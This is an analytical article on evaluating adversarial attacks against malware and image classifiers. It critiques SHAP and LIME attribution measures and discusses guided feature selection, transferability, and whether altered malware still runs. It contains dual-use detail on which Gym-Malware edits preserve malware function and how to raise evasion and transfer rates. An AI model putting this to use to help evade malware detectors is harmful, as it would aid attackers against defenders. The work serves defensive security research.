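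*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports a related effect in one of ResNet-18's deeper layers, where images altered by a multi-step attack activated 2.8 times as many learned patterns as unaltered images. A one-step attack made almost no difference in that layer.

These side effects complicate PSPP for digits, because PSPP also credits pixels for pushing the classifier toward wrong labels it has no chance of choosing. In the truck example, a pixel would get credit for promoting "ship", although the attack succeeded because the classifier chose "car". The payoff z(S) counts only the gap between "car" and "truck".

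### What a share of helpful pixels can mean

If changes don't interact, applying each one alone, undoing it and computing its Shapley value all give the same answer. If they do interact, the share of helpful pixels depends on the test. For A and B, the share is 0% if the tester applies each change alone, and 100% if the tester undoes one change at a time or uses Shapley values.

A change can even oppose an attack on average and still be essential to it. Here is another pair of changes, C and D:

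| Changes applied | Payoff | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.0 | true |
| C only | −5.0 | true |
| D only | −0.5 | true |
| Both | +0.5 | target |

C lowers the payoff by 3 on its own but raises it by 1 once D is in place. Its Shapley value is the average of these two effects, −1, so C counts as opposing the attack. D has a Shapley value of 3.5, and the two values add up to the total effect of 2.5. Judged by Shapley values, only one of the two changes helped, although the attack needed both.

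The share that helped also depends on the size of the unit. If C and D belong to the same block, that block raises the payoff by 2.5, and 100% of the blocks help. Xu and colleagues used blocks of 169 pixels, so even if they had kept the negative effects, their results wouldn't give the share of individual pixels that helped.

Shapley values can't show whether an attack needed a particular change, because they reduce the change's effects in many different combinations to one number. Bordt (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, shows that they fully recover a model only if its features don't interact. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) advises against using them to measure importance outside narrow settings where their meaning is clear. Their meaning is clear for a perturbation, where each value is the average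 effect of a change over all the orders in which a tester could apply the changes.

A researcher who reports a share of helpful pixels should therefore state the payoff, the starting point, the size of the unit and the test. Reporting both the effect of each change alone and the effect of undoing it would also help. If the two effects have the same sign for nearly every pixel, the share is less likely to depend on the choice of test. If the signs often differ, as they do for C, a single percentage leaves out most of what happened.

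In Amich and Eshete's digit experiment, 49% of the changed pixels in an average image pushed toward the correct digit. Their version of SHAP also averages over combinations, so some of those pixels may resemble C. Undoing all of that 49% at once would strengthen the attack if the pixels didn't interact, but if they do, it could restore the correct label instead.

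## Can attributions tell helpful changes from opposing ones?

Even when no features interact, an attribution can have the wrong sign for judging an attack, because it may use a different baseline. An attack changes a feature from its original value, but SHAP usually compares the new value with an average over background inputs, such as a sample of the training data.

### Different starting points

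Suppose a linear malware detector gives a feature a weight of −1, so that higher values make a file look more benign. An attack raises the feature from 0 to 1, which lowers the malware score by 1, so the change helped. But if the feature averages 3 in the background files, its SHAP value is

−1 × (1 − 3) = +2.

The attribution points toward malware because 1 is low compared with the average file, and low values of this feature look malicious. This correctly describes the altered file. But Amich and Eshete's measures would count the change as opposing, even though it moved the score toward "benign".

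For a feature with weight wᵢ, original value xᵢ, altered value x'ᵢ and background average bᵢ, the two quantities in a linear model are

attribution = wᵢ(x'ᵢ − bᵢ)

effect of the change = wᵢ(x'ᵢ − xᵢ).

If the weight isn't zero, the signs are opposite, and the error occurs, exactly when an attack moves a feature's value toward the background average but stops short of it. An attacker who tries to make malware resemble ordinary files may do this often.

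This reversal cannot happen in a linear model if the attack switches on a present/absent feature. The original value is 0, the altered value is 1, and the background average, bᵢ, is the share of background files with the feature, which cannot exceed 1. The attribution is wᵢ(1 − bᵢ), which has the same sign as the effect, wᵢ, or is zero if every background file has the feature. But if 95% of the background files have the feature, the attribution is only a twentieth of the effect, and a small estimation error could reverse its sign.

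The problem is more likely to affect the digit experiment, where the noise brightened dark pixels around the digit. Near the edge of an MNIST image, average brightness is almost zero, so a linear model's attributions would have the right signs. Near the centre, where many digits have ink, a pixel might average 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raising it from 0 to 0.2 would give the wrong sign. If the background was a sample of ordinary digits, some of the 49% of pixels counted as opposing may have helped. But the error also makes some opposing changes count as helpful, so with random noise the share might stay close to half.

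Amich and Eshete describe LIME as using zero as its baseline. In a linear model, this gives the right sign whenever an attack raises a feature that is never negative. The sign can still be wrong if the score is curved, as in the earlier file-size example. The software also may not have used zero. In their follow-up experiment, Amich and Eshete used attributions to choose absent features to add, but an absent feature is already zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing. The software may have drawn substitute values from other files, in which case the EMBER figures could have the same problem as SHAP.

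The background can also reverse the sign of a Shapley value when the score is curved. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses the score x₁ − x₂² at x₂ = 4, where a small increase in x₂ lowers the score. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the background, the average of x₂² is 13 and the Shapley value of x₂ is −16 + 13 = −3. With the same score formula and input, a spread from 2 to 8 gives an average of 28 and a Shapley value of +12.

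According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), tabular data rarely has a neutral baseline, and choosing zero, the mean or the median can greatly alter the attributions. Grouping a feature's values into ranges can also alter them. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), researchers did this with age while keeping the classifier fixed, and 45% to 94% of the inputs, depending on the test condition, had a large change in SHAP attribution without a change of label.

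For an attack, the natural starting point is the original input, which the Shapley values in the previous section used.

### When malware features depend on each other

SHAP has to compute the classifier's score with some features missing, and it commonly fills in their values in one of two ways. Interventional SHAP uses values from background files, regardless of the features that remain, while conditional SHAP uses values typical of files that share the remaining features. In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (September 2026) prove one result about the interventional version and three about the conditional.

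If groups of features depend on each other, interventional SHAP fills in combinations that don't follow the distribution of real files. For example, it might combine one program's byte counts with another's entropy, although no single file could have both. The classifier never learned to score such combinations.

Unrealistic feature combinations matter less for judging an attack than for explaining malware, because an attack in feature space often creates such combinations itself, and judging it means measuring how the classifier responds to them. But a Shapley value averages over many combinations far from the attacked file, and the classifier's odd scores on those can still outweigh the effect of the attacker's change.

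Conditional SHAP can give credit to features that the classifier doesn't use. If m features carry exactly the same information and the classifier uses only one, each receives 1/m of the credit. For example, if a feature had an attribution of 0.6 and three redundant features were added, all four would get 0.15. The sign of the original feature's attribution stays the same, but a count of helpful and opposing changes could include three that don't affect the classifier's output.

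An unused feature can also receive credit if it is merely correlated with a used one. For a classifier that uses only feature B, the conditional SHAP value of an unused feature R is

½ · (average score of files with this value of R − average score of all files).

Suppose a detector ignores a certain text string, and its average malware score is 0.5 overall and 0.8 among files that contain the string. The string's attribution should be zero, but conditional SHAP gives it +0.15. In another collection, where files with the string average 0.3, the value would be −0.10. Adding the string is neutral, but a tester would count it as opposing the attack with the first collection and as helping it with the second. Interventional SHAP avoids this error because adding or removing only the string never changes the score.

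Mohseni and colleagues examined three malware datasets to see how much real features depend on each other. In EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, the byte counts, text strings and byte entropy formed a correlated cluster. For EMBER-2024, they instead measured how much information pairs of feature groups provided together beyond what each group provided separately. The largest values, about 0.20 bits, were among groups that describe a file's layout, imports and digital signature.

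The loss of credit was tested only on EMBER-2018, by adding exact copies of features. With 20 features and one copy of each, the originals' total attribution in a LightGBM detector fell from 4.08 to 2.061, close to the predicted half. As the number of copies rose to 100, the loss averaged 44.6%. An XGBoost detector, also built from decision trees, gave less regular results, with an average loss of 37.9%. Some of its feature groups lost more than 80% of their credit, and a few gained credit.

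It is unclear how much of this is an error in SHAP. Mohseni and colleagues describe the detectors as fixed, but they explain the results partly by which copies the trees used in their tests, which suggests they trained the trees with the copies present. If the trees used the copies, the copies deserved some credit. Sign reversals are mathematically possible, but the experiments didn't measure them, so their frequency in practice is unknown.

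None of the four results directly covers Amich and Eshete's malware figures, which come from LIME. But LIME has a version of the first problem, because setting random features to zero also produces feature combinations that no real file has.

### What the sign can reveal about the classifier

A more general result applies to any attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, as SHAP does. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the input's score and the background average. Linearity means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

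*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such attributions can be useless for predicting how a flexible classifier responds to a small change in a feature. For example, suppose a classifier with one feature gives an input a score of 0.6, and raising the feature slightly would increase that score. If the average score over the background is 0.4, the attribution is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. A second classifier might behave identically near this input but average 0.8 over the background, which makes the attribution −0.2. The signs differ because the attribution depends on scores far from the input, which can vary without affecting the scores nearby.

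A rule that uses only the attribution to decide whether the score is rising or falling therefore can't beat a coin toss in the worst case. Its lowest success rate on any rising classifier and its lowest success rate on any falling classifier add up to at most 100%, and a coin toss gets 50% on each.

The theorem requires features with more than a few possible values and a background that includes inputs some distance away. It could therefore apply to the digit experiment, but not to CuckooTrace, whose features are yes-or-no. It also doesn't apply to any of the LIME results, because LIME isn't complete. Linear models are exempt too, but only if the reader divides the attribution by the difference between the feature's value and the background average, rather than reading only its sign. In this section's first example, which was linear, the division gives +2 / (1 − 3) = −1, the correct weight.

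A worst-case result doesn't show how often the signs are wrong in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how often they are wrong on average for simple formulas of the form axⁿ − x, with a chosen at random. Under the conditions they set, the attribution and the slope had different signs for between a quarter and a half of the formulas.

They then tested neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, including MNIST. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and sampled 20 inputs. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution predicted which direction gave the higher average output. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all of these tests.

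LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was about as good as guessing on the image datasets. These results cast more doubt on the digit figures than on the malware figures. Even the LIME result is only partly reassuring, because this version of LIME sampled small variations around each input instead of setting features to zero.

### Disagreement between explanation methods

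Explanation methods sometimes give the same feature opposite signs. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compared six methods on four neural networks: two for Android malware, one for malicious PDF files and one for vulnerable source code. In one piece of code, LRP, which traces a prediction backward through the network, gave two variables positive attributions, while LIME gave them negative ones. In another, which contained an error that could overflow memory, LIME gave a negative attribution to a function call that another method rated as important evidence of the error.

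In tests on weather and credit data, *XALIGN* (2026) also found that LIME and two versions of SHAP sometimes disagreed on the direction of a feature's effect. *GRANITE* (2026) traces such disagreements to how the methods replace missing features and treat interactions between features.

Two attribution methods can give a feature opposite signs and both be correct, because one may compare the file with zero and the other with an average file. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore treats disagreement as informative only when the methods share a starting point and handle missing features the same way. Checking whether either method used the attack's own starting point is more useful for judging an attack than checking whether the methods agree.

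Warnecke and colleagues also found that SHAP returned only zeros when too few of its sampled variants changed the label. In one Android detector, setting random features to zero rarely turned a benign app into malware, because a few features were enough to make an app look malicious while many made it look benign. For more than 65% of the dataset, fewer than 5% of the variants changed label, and Warnecke and colleagues expected meaningless explanations for these apps.

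Malware that has evaded detection also has a benign label, so it could have the same problem. The problem is probably less common there, because removing the attacker's additions can restore the malware label. If an explanation is blank, every change looks neutral, which lowers both the precision and the error measured for that file.

Amich and Eshete based their choice of LIME for malware on two comparisons, one of them by Warnecke and colleagues. Warnecke's group recommends LIME only when the tester has no access to the network's internal calculations. Two methods that use those calculations, LRP and integrated gradients, were better overall. But they don't work on decision trees, and five of the seven malware classifiers in the 2021 experiments were trees, collections of trees, or a linear model whose weights already give the attributions.

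### Stability and correctness

Amich and Eshete acknowledge that their explanation methods can be inaccurate and can vary between runs. They ran SHAP 100 times on one MNIST image, and the values differed by only about 1% on average. *EG-Booster* adds that repeated runs mainly change the size of an attribution and seldom its sign.

One image is little evidence, and the effect of a 1% difference depends on what it is a percentage of. If each attribution varied by 1% of its own size, none would change sign. But if the typical variation was 1% of the largest attribution, a pixel with a much smaller one could easily change sign. Such pixels may be common in an image full of faint noise.

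*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that almost no pair of runs differed greatly in overall numerical distance. With one type of neural network, however, the three highest-ranked features differed by more than a random baseline in 24% to 49% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. These figures concern rankings, not signs, but they show that a small average difference can hide changes in individual features.

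For *EG-Booster*, Amich and Eshete compared up to ten runs on 1,000 images per attack. The network's final labels were almost always the same, even though SHAP's top ten features varied. But the method tests the label after removing each change and restores the change if the network returns to the correct answer, which helps keep the final label stable even when some of the attributed directions are wrong. Amich and Eshete recognise that the method's success still depends on accurate directions.

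A stable attribution can also be consistently wrong, as in the linear example at the start of this section, where an exact calculation would give +2 every time. In the comparison by Warnecke and colleagues, the simple gradient method gave identical results in every run on the source-code detector, while LIME's top ten features overlapped by less than half between runs. But removing the features that LIME rated highest reduced the detector's confidence much more than removing those the gradient method rated highest, so the less stable method was better at finding the features that mattered.

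Logistic regression allows a stricter test, because switching on a feature moves the score in the same direction in every file. In the follow-up experiment, Amich and Eshete used attributions to choose which features to change. For this classifier, if the attributions had been correct both before and after the attack, every change would have counted as helpful afterwards. Instead, an average of 6% of the changes in each file counted as opposing, so the attributions for those features must have had the wrong sign either before or after the attack.

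That 6% is a lower bound on the errors in the two sets of explanations combined, because it leaves out features whose signs were wrong both times. But random signs would have disagreed about half the time, so LIME seems to have captured real information about this classifier. For the random forest, 51% of the chosen changes counted as opposing after the attack, according to the attributions. Some of those reversals may be real, because a feature's effect in a forest can depend on the other features.

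### Undoing each change

The most direct way to check a sign is to undo the change and see how the score moves. If s is the malware score and x' is the attacked file, the effect of change i is

eᵢ = s(x') − s(x' with feature i restored).

A negative eᵢ means the change helped the attack, given the other changes. A positive eᵢ means it opposed the attack, and zero means it was neutral. The tester then compares the sign of eᵢ with that of the attribution toward "malware". For digits, s should be the correct label's score minus the score of the wrong label the network chose.

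Here are four changes to a file in a linear detector, starting with the example above:

| Feature | Weight | Original → altered | Background average | Attribution | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 → 1 | 3 | +2 | −1 |
| 2 | +0.5 | 2 → 4 | 1 | +1.5 | +1 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 → 2 | 0.5 | −3 | −2 |
| 4 | +1 | 5 → 3 | 2 | +1 | −2 |

Only the second of the four changes opposed the attack, so the opposing share is 25%. The attributions indicate three opposing changes, which would make the share 75%.

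This check runs the classifier once on the attacked input and once for each changed feature, so an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, takes at most 785 runs. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend running the classifier repeatedly, but one of their examples needs roughly 20,000 runs to detect, with over 90% sensitivity, whether ten features affect the score anywhere within a range. The undo check needs far fewer runs because it compares only two known values of each feature.

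Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, used a similar approach to test SHAP and LIME on models that predict house prices and wine quality. They shifted individual features and compared how far the prediction moved with the size of the attribution. For house prices, the highest-rated feature moved the prediction no more than the lowest-rated one in 6% of cases. For wine quality, this happened in 20% to 26% of cases.

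Spieker and colleagues also found that 26% to 33% of the features rated nearly irrelevant still affected the prediction or the explanation by more than the allowed tolerance. This casts doubt on using near-zero attributions to identify neutral changes. But they ignored the signs of the attributions and shifted each feature by a fixed amount instead of restoring an earlier value, so their results don't give an error rate for separating helpful changes from opposing ones.

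Amich and Eshete don't report checking the attributions for their eight classifiers by undoing changes and rerunning the classifier. For logistic regression, they wouldn't have needed to rerun it, because its weights show whether each change helped or opposed evasion. They could have used the weights to find how much of the 39% opposing share actually opposed evasion.

The undo check can mislead in the same ways as any test that removes one change at a time. Changes that can replace each other look neutral, and a change like C in the previous section looks helpful despite its negative Shapley value. A disagreement between the undo check and a Shapley value may come from an interaction between changes rather than an error. Shapley values can also hide effects. *Null importance* (2026) points out that a feature's positive and negative contributions can cancel out to zero.

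The score can also fail to show a change's effect. When a neural network's output probability is close to 0 or 1, undoing a change may barely move it, so it is better to use the score before the network converts it into a probability. A decision tree's output moves in steps, so a change that brings a feature close to a step without crossing it has no measurable effect. The check also requires access to the detector's score, not just its label.

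A single edit to a real program can change several features at once, and testers can often undo only the whole edit, as in the removal tests on malware. They therefore can't check the attribution of each feature change separately.

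## Does a larger share of helpful changes make an attack stronger?

An attacker might have no reason to care about the share of helpful changes, even if testers could measure it perfectly, because the attacker only needs a wrong label. The ten-feature file from earlier gets past its detector with four helpful changes out of ten. A version with only three changes, all helpful, also gets past it, and the two files are equally dangerous once past the detector.

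This objection is right that an evasion rate measures how often an attack fooled a particular classifier. Amich and Eshete note that many files evaded detection despite having few helpful changes. Those evasions were real, so "false sense of evasion success" is too strong if it implies they were not. But Amich and Eshete also argue that an attack with many unhelpful changes might perform poorly on other kinds of data or features. If so, the share of helpful changes would help predict how an attack performs beyond the inputs already tested. It might also show how many changes an attacker could drop, or which features a defender should protect.

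### Letting attributions choose the features

In their follow-up experiment, Amich and Eshete explained each original input, then let the attack change only the features that pushed the classifier toward the correct label. The table compares the original attack with this guided version. HCR is meant to be the share of inputs that evaded with mostly helpful changes, and APE is the average share of opposing changes.

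| Classifier | Accuracy after the attack | HCR | APE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CuckooTrace, multilayer perceptron | 6.05% → 0% | 34.56% → 92.03% | 32.96% → 14.22% |
| CuckooTrace, logistic regression | 21.75% → 0% | 34.96% → 96.25% | 38.92% → 6% |
| CuckooTrace, random forest | 18.61% → 0% | 36.09% → 48.53% | 60.73% → 51.31% |
| CuckooTrace, decision tree | 7.8% → 1.41% | 66.85% → 98.84% | 37.86% → 3.41% |
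| CuckooTrace, extra trees | 16.27% → 0% | 33.41% → 48.11% | 54.62% → 1.21% |
| EMBER, LightGBM | 56.06% → 27.16% | 95.03% → 99.58% | 7.47% → 2.69% |
| EMBER, deep neural network | 12.08% → 11.7% | 96.72% → 97.8% | 4.89% → 2.71% |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 33.1% → 24.67% | 44.31% → 64.5% | 49.40% → 43.4% |

Accuracy fell by a further 13.4 percentage points on average, and APE fell by about 20 points. Amich and Eshete report an average rise in HCR of 27 points, but the values in their tables average 25.5. The APE average depends heavily on the extra trees classifier, whose 1.21% figure may be a misprint. Across the other seven classifiers, APE fell by an average of 15.5 points.

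The guided attacks therefore had a larger share of helpful changes and fooled the classifiers more often. But across the eight classifiers, the fall in APE correlated only weakly with the fall in accuracy (about 0.1). LightGBM lost the most accuracy, 28.9 points, although its HCR was already 95% and had little room to rise. The guided attack may have found changes with larger effects, but neither HCR nor APE measures the size of a change's effect.

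The correlation is low partly because four classifiers reached 0% accuracy and couldn't fall further. It is about 0.66 when measured against the share of the remaining accuracy that the guided attack removed. However, most of that correlation comes from the difference between CuckooTrace and the other two datasets, and eight classifiers are too few to establish whether a larger share of helpful changes makes an attack stronger.

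The random forest results show most clearly that an attack can be strong without mostly helpful changes. Every file evaded the random forest under the guided attack, yet on average 51% of the changes in a file worked against the attack. The earlier doubt about how Amich and Eshete calculated HCR doesn't matter here, because all three possible calculations give the same result when every file evades. The HCR of 48.53% means that just over half of the files evaded without a majority of helpful changes, at least according to LIME.

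### Choosing and grading with the same tool

The experiments used LIME both to choose the changes to the malware and to evaluate them, and used SHAP for both steps on the digits. Some of the improvement in HCR and APE may therefore be circular. Suppose a classifier ignores a feature, but LIME wrongly associates its absence with malware and its presence with benign files. The guided attack will add the feature, and the evaluation will count the addition as helpful even though the classifier's malware score hasn't changed.

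The fall in accuracy isn't circular evidence, because it depends on the classifier's own labels. It suggests that the attributions contained useful information about these classifiers, but it doesn't show that the larger share of helpful changes caused the additional evasions. To test that, researchers could choose the features with one method and grade them with another, such as undoing each change. They would also need to compare attacks that made the same number of changes, and the published tables don't include that number.

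### Fewer changes at the same evasion rate

*EG-Booster*, the later method by Amich and Eshete, revises the perturbation produced by an existing image attack. It undoes changes to pixels that already counted against the correct label, unless this would spoil a successful evasion. If the attack still fails, EG-Booster adds or enlarges changes to pixels that support the correct label, within the original limit. Amich and Eshete tried it with seven attacks on three networks, using six combinations of attack and limit on each network.

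| Network | Average evasion rate | Average change in the number of altered features |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 62.2% → 91.0% | −0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 55.4% → 61.5% | −47.6% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 48.1% → 53.5% | −44.5% |

The reported average gains of 28.78%, 6.23% and 5.41% are percentage points. Recalculating them from the individual results gives 28.78, 6.16 and 5.40.

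An attack can become more efficient without fooling the network more often. One attack that searches for small perturbations fooled the ordinary CIFAR-10 network on 99.22% of images both before and after the revision, but the revised perturbations changed 52% fewer values on average. Some of the removed changes may have been redundant rather than unhelpful.

On MNIST, *EG-Booster* raised the one-step attack's evasion rate from 28.20% to 89.71% and the number of altered pixels by 14%. It can turn a failed attack into a success only by undoing changes that hindered the attack or by adding new ones. The increase in altered pixels suggests that additions accounted for much of the improvement.

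Some of the MNIST gains may also reflect weak starting attacks. A repeated-step attack fooled the network on 99.80% of images when the L₂ norm of the perturbation was limited to 0.3, but on only 55.09% when the L∞ norm had the same limit. The L∞ attack should have done at least as well, because a perturbation with an L₂ norm of 0.3 or less changes no pixel by more than 0.3 and so also meets the L∞ limit. Unless the table mislabels the limits, the L∞ attack missed many perturbations that would have worked. *EG-Booster* raised the L∞ attack's success rate to 88.69%, still below the L₂ attack's rate without *EG-Booster*.

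### Does guided choice beat random choice?

In *EAGLE*, Shu and Yan (2023) compared guided and random choice of features on Android malware. They attacked random forests and neural networks trained on four kinds of features: requested permissions, pairs of consecutive machine instructions, calls to sensitive system functions, and a graph of which functions call one another. When they used LIME to choose the features, 92.4% to 100% of the files evaded detection, depending on the classifier and the collection of apps.

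They then repeated the attack with features chosen at random and with those that mattered most to the classifier overall. These are the evasion rates for the random forests on the smaller of their two collections:

| Features | Chosen at random | Most important overall | Chosen by LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction pairs | 15.5% | 80.1% | 100% |
| System-function calls | 99.4% | 98.8% | 100% |
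| Function-call graph | 6.8% | 5.0% | 95.0% |

Choosing changes with LIME instead of at random made a very large difference for instruction pairs and call graphs, but none for permissions. Against the neural networks on the same apps, random choice matched LIME for all four kinds of features. Shu and Yan didn't measure the share of helpful changes, but random choice presumably made more changes that didn't help. If so, those extra changes didn't affect the evasion rate when the classifier was easy enough to fool.

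This comparison tests more than feature choice, because LIME also indicated a range of values for each feature, whereas the random attack set values between 0 and 100. The random attack was also partly guided, since it kept the best of ten variants in each round.

When Shu and Yan replaced LIME with SHAP, guided choice sometimes did worse than random choice. With SHAP, 40.1% of the files evaded the neural network trained on system-function calls, compared with 100% with random choice. For the random forest trained on permissions from the larger collection, the rates were 39.7% and 97.1%.

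Shu and Yan point out that SHAP doesn't supply ranges of values, but the random attack didn't have them either. They also suggest that features with a large average effect may not be the best ones for changing a particular file's label. SHAP's slowness may have contributed too, since they counted any attack that took more than 24 hours as a failure.

### Why redundant changes may help an attack transfer

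An attacker without access to the target classifier can create a perturbation using another classifier and hope that it transfers. The share of helpful changes doesn't necessarily indicate how likely the perturbation is to transfer.

Suppose two perturbations each contain two changes and raise the payoff by 2 on the network used to create them. In the independent perturbation, each change adds 1 whether or not the other is present. In the cooperative perturbation, neither change has any effect without the other. A tester who undoes one change at a time will count all four changes as helpful.

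Now suppose each change has a 50% chance of working on another network, where a rise of 1 is enough to flip the label. The independent pair succeeds if at least one change works, so its chance of success is 75%. The cooperative pair needs both changes to work, so its chance is 25%. The pairs do differ in interaction, which is the changes' joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. Interaction is 0 for the independent pair and 2 for the cooperative pair.

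Wang, Ren and colleagues found this pattern in photograph classifiers. They varied an attack's settings while keeping the size of the perturbations fixed, then tested how well the perturbations transferred between networks of different designs (two ResNets and two DenseNets). Settings that produced stronger interactions on the source network generally produced weaker effects on the target. Each data point was an average over all the test images, so the results don't show whether weaker interactions predict better transfer for individual images.

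They then changed the attack so that it maximised

loss − λ · average interaction,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. To save computation, they measured interactions between squares in a 16-by-16 grid rather than between pixels. With a limit on the change to each pixel, the success rate rose in all 39 pairings of a single source network with a different target. The average gain was about 20 percentage points, and the individual gains ranged from 6.7 to 30.0. From DenseNet-201 to Inception-v4, for example, the rate rose from 37.6% to 63.0%.

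The penalty roughly doubled or tripled the success rates against three adversarially trained targets, but the rates stayed below 30%. Wang, Ren and colleagues chose the step for every attack that had transferred best on the other images. An attacker with no access to the target couldn't do this, so the absolute rates are probably somewhat too high.

When perturbations were created on three networks at once, the penalty reduced the success rate against one of those networks, ResNet-152, from 99.9% to 94.1%. But it raised the rate against five of the six networks outside the group, including Inception-v4, where the rate rose from 60.5% to 78.0%.

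Reducing interactions between changes can make a perturbation more redundant, because the average interaction falls when each change becomes less necessary. If either of two changes is enough to flip the label on the source network, one of them is redundant there, but having both helps if only one works on another network.

Removing every redundant change may therefore make an attack more efficient but less likely to transfer. *EG-Booster* measures evasion, the number of changes, stability and running time, but not transfer, so its results can't confirm this. SparseFool's perturbations transfer poorly, which is consistent with it.

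### How firm is the link between interactions and transfer?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, extend the argument to twelve existing methods for improving transfer. They argue that all twelve reduce interactions, although their inventors had other aims. In their simplified model, the interaction between changes a and b is approximately

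I_ab ≈ δ_a H_ab δ_b,

where δ_a and δ_b are the sizes of the changes and H_ab measures how much changing one feature alters the slope of the loss for the other. If the loss is a simple weighted sum, H_ab is zero and the changes don't interact.

The model leaves out the loss function's more complicated curvature and assumes that the perturbation doesn't greatly change which of the network's units are active. It also leaves out clipping and the sign operation, although many attacks use both. These simplifications make the proofs possible but make it less certain that the results apply to real attacks.

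Linking interactions to transfer requires further assumptions about how networks differ. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a network that ranks "dog" as the second most likely label for an image of a cat. An attack on that network will push the image toward "dog", which may be of little use against a network that ranks "horse" second. If several wrong labels are about equally likely, the attack mainly makes "cat" less likely, which is more likely to work on other networks. This explanation is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that transfer depends on differences between networks that nobody knows in advance.

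Later papers have used the link as a premise. *Semantic-Aligned Adversarial Evolution Triangle for High-Transferability Vision-Language Attack* (2024), which concerns models that match images with text, calculates that its perturbations have weaker interactions than those of an earlier method and concludes that they will transfer better. That conclusion is too strong, because a correlation across attacks doesn't guarantee that a new attack with weaker interactions will transfer better. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) also uses weaker interactions to support its method, but notes that several factors affect transfer.

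One such factor may be how networks store information. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) sets out to test whether attacks transfer better between networks that arrange overlapping concepts in similar ways. Both explanations could be right, since one concerns the perturbation and the other the similarity of the networks.

Shu and Yan's results also show that transfer depends on more than how well an attack works on its original target. Their direct attacks on random forests and neural networks had similarly high evasion rates. But files created to evade a random forest also evaded the corresponding neural network 66.3% of the time on average, while the reverse happened only 8.4% of the time. The results behind the 66.3% average ranged from 11% to 100%, depending on the features and the collection of apps.

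### Deciding which features to defend

Knowing which changes helped is more useful to a defender than knowing what share of them did. Two attacks might both have a share of 40% but exploit different features. If changing one feature helped in 900 of 1,000 evasions, that feature is an obvious candidate for protection, however many useless changes the attack also made.

A feature that is easy to exploit also isn't necessarily hard to defend. Shu and Yan retrained the classifiers with evasive files added to the training data, then attacked them again. For the random forests on the smaller collection, only 2.1% of the files now evaded the permissions classifier and 12.8% evaded the one trained on system-function calls. The rates for instruction pairs and call graphs were still 91.5% and 95.7%. Retraining worked best for the features that an attacker could previously exploit by making random changes,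 and the same was true on the larger collection. Shu and Yan conclude that such features can still strengthen a detector that combines several classifiers, if its training includes evasive files.

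## What else can make an evasion rate too high?

An evasion rate could be too high even if every change in the attack helped it evade detection. The altered malware may no longer run, for example, or the attack may have fooled only one part of an antivirus product.

### Programs that no longer work

Malware that evades detection but crashes on launch is useless to an attacker, yet it still counts as an evasion. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018) introduced Gym-Malware, a tool that learns by trial and error which edits to Windows malware get past a detector. Song and colleagues later applied its edits, one at a time, to 50 malware files and compared each file's behaviour before and after in a sandbox, an isolated test computer. Only 93 of the 253 rewritten files (37%) still behaved as before. With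 the more careful edits in their own tool, MAB-Malware, 217 of 225 did (96%).

Suppose an attack evades a detector with 90 of 100 files. If only 37% of the evading files still work, the rate falls to

0.90 × 0.37 = 0.33, or 33%.

Song and colleagues measured the 37% on rewritten files in general, whether or not they evaded detection. Applying it to evading files assumes that evasion and breakage are independent. Without that assumption, if 90 of 100 files evade detection and 37 of 100 still work, between 27 and 37 could do both.

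The assumption could easily fail, because an edit that overwrites part of a program may destroy the code that the detector recognised. Broken files would then evade more often than working ones. But Gym-Malware's edit that appends data to the end of a file left 45 of 48 files working, so an attack that relied on this edit would lose few of its evasions. Attacks also often combine several edits, each of which could break the file.

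Anderson and colleagues had assumed that their edits, by design, would not break files, but when they ran ten of their evading files, only eight executed properly. They suggest that some malware deliberately bends the rules of the Windows file format, which can defeat editing software that relies on those rules. If 80% of all their evading files worked, their highest evasion rate would fall from 24% to about 19%. But with only ten files tested, the true share that run could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, and a program that runs may still have lost some of its harmful behaviour.

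*Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) reports another test of Gym-Malware's edits, this time on 100 benign programs. An edited program passed if at least two of three aspects of its sandbox behaviour matched the original's.

| Gym-Malware edit | Malware still working, Song and colleagues | Benign programs still working, *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* |
|---|---|---|
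| Append data to the end of the file | 94% | 100% |
| Remove debugging information | 38% | 90% |
| Rename a section | 23% | 89% |
| Clear the checksum | 19% | 89% |
| Append data to a section | 23% | 8% |
| Add a section | 23% | 4% |

Both tests found serious problems, but their results differ by up to 70 percentage points on the same edit. The 2023 test used benign programs because malware can detect a sandbox and change its behaviour. But benign programs probably follow the file format more closely, which may explain why three of the edits seemed much safer in that test. It is therefore better to test the evading files themselves and report the share of files that both evade detection and still work.

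### How thorough is the check?

Many earlier studies of Android attacks checked only that an altered app could be installed and started. Malicious code often runs in the background, so an app that has lost it can still start normally. Scano and colleagues compared this check with two stricter ones: first whether the app ran without errors, then whether it called the same system functions as the original.

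| Attack | Installs | Runs without errors | Calls the same functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
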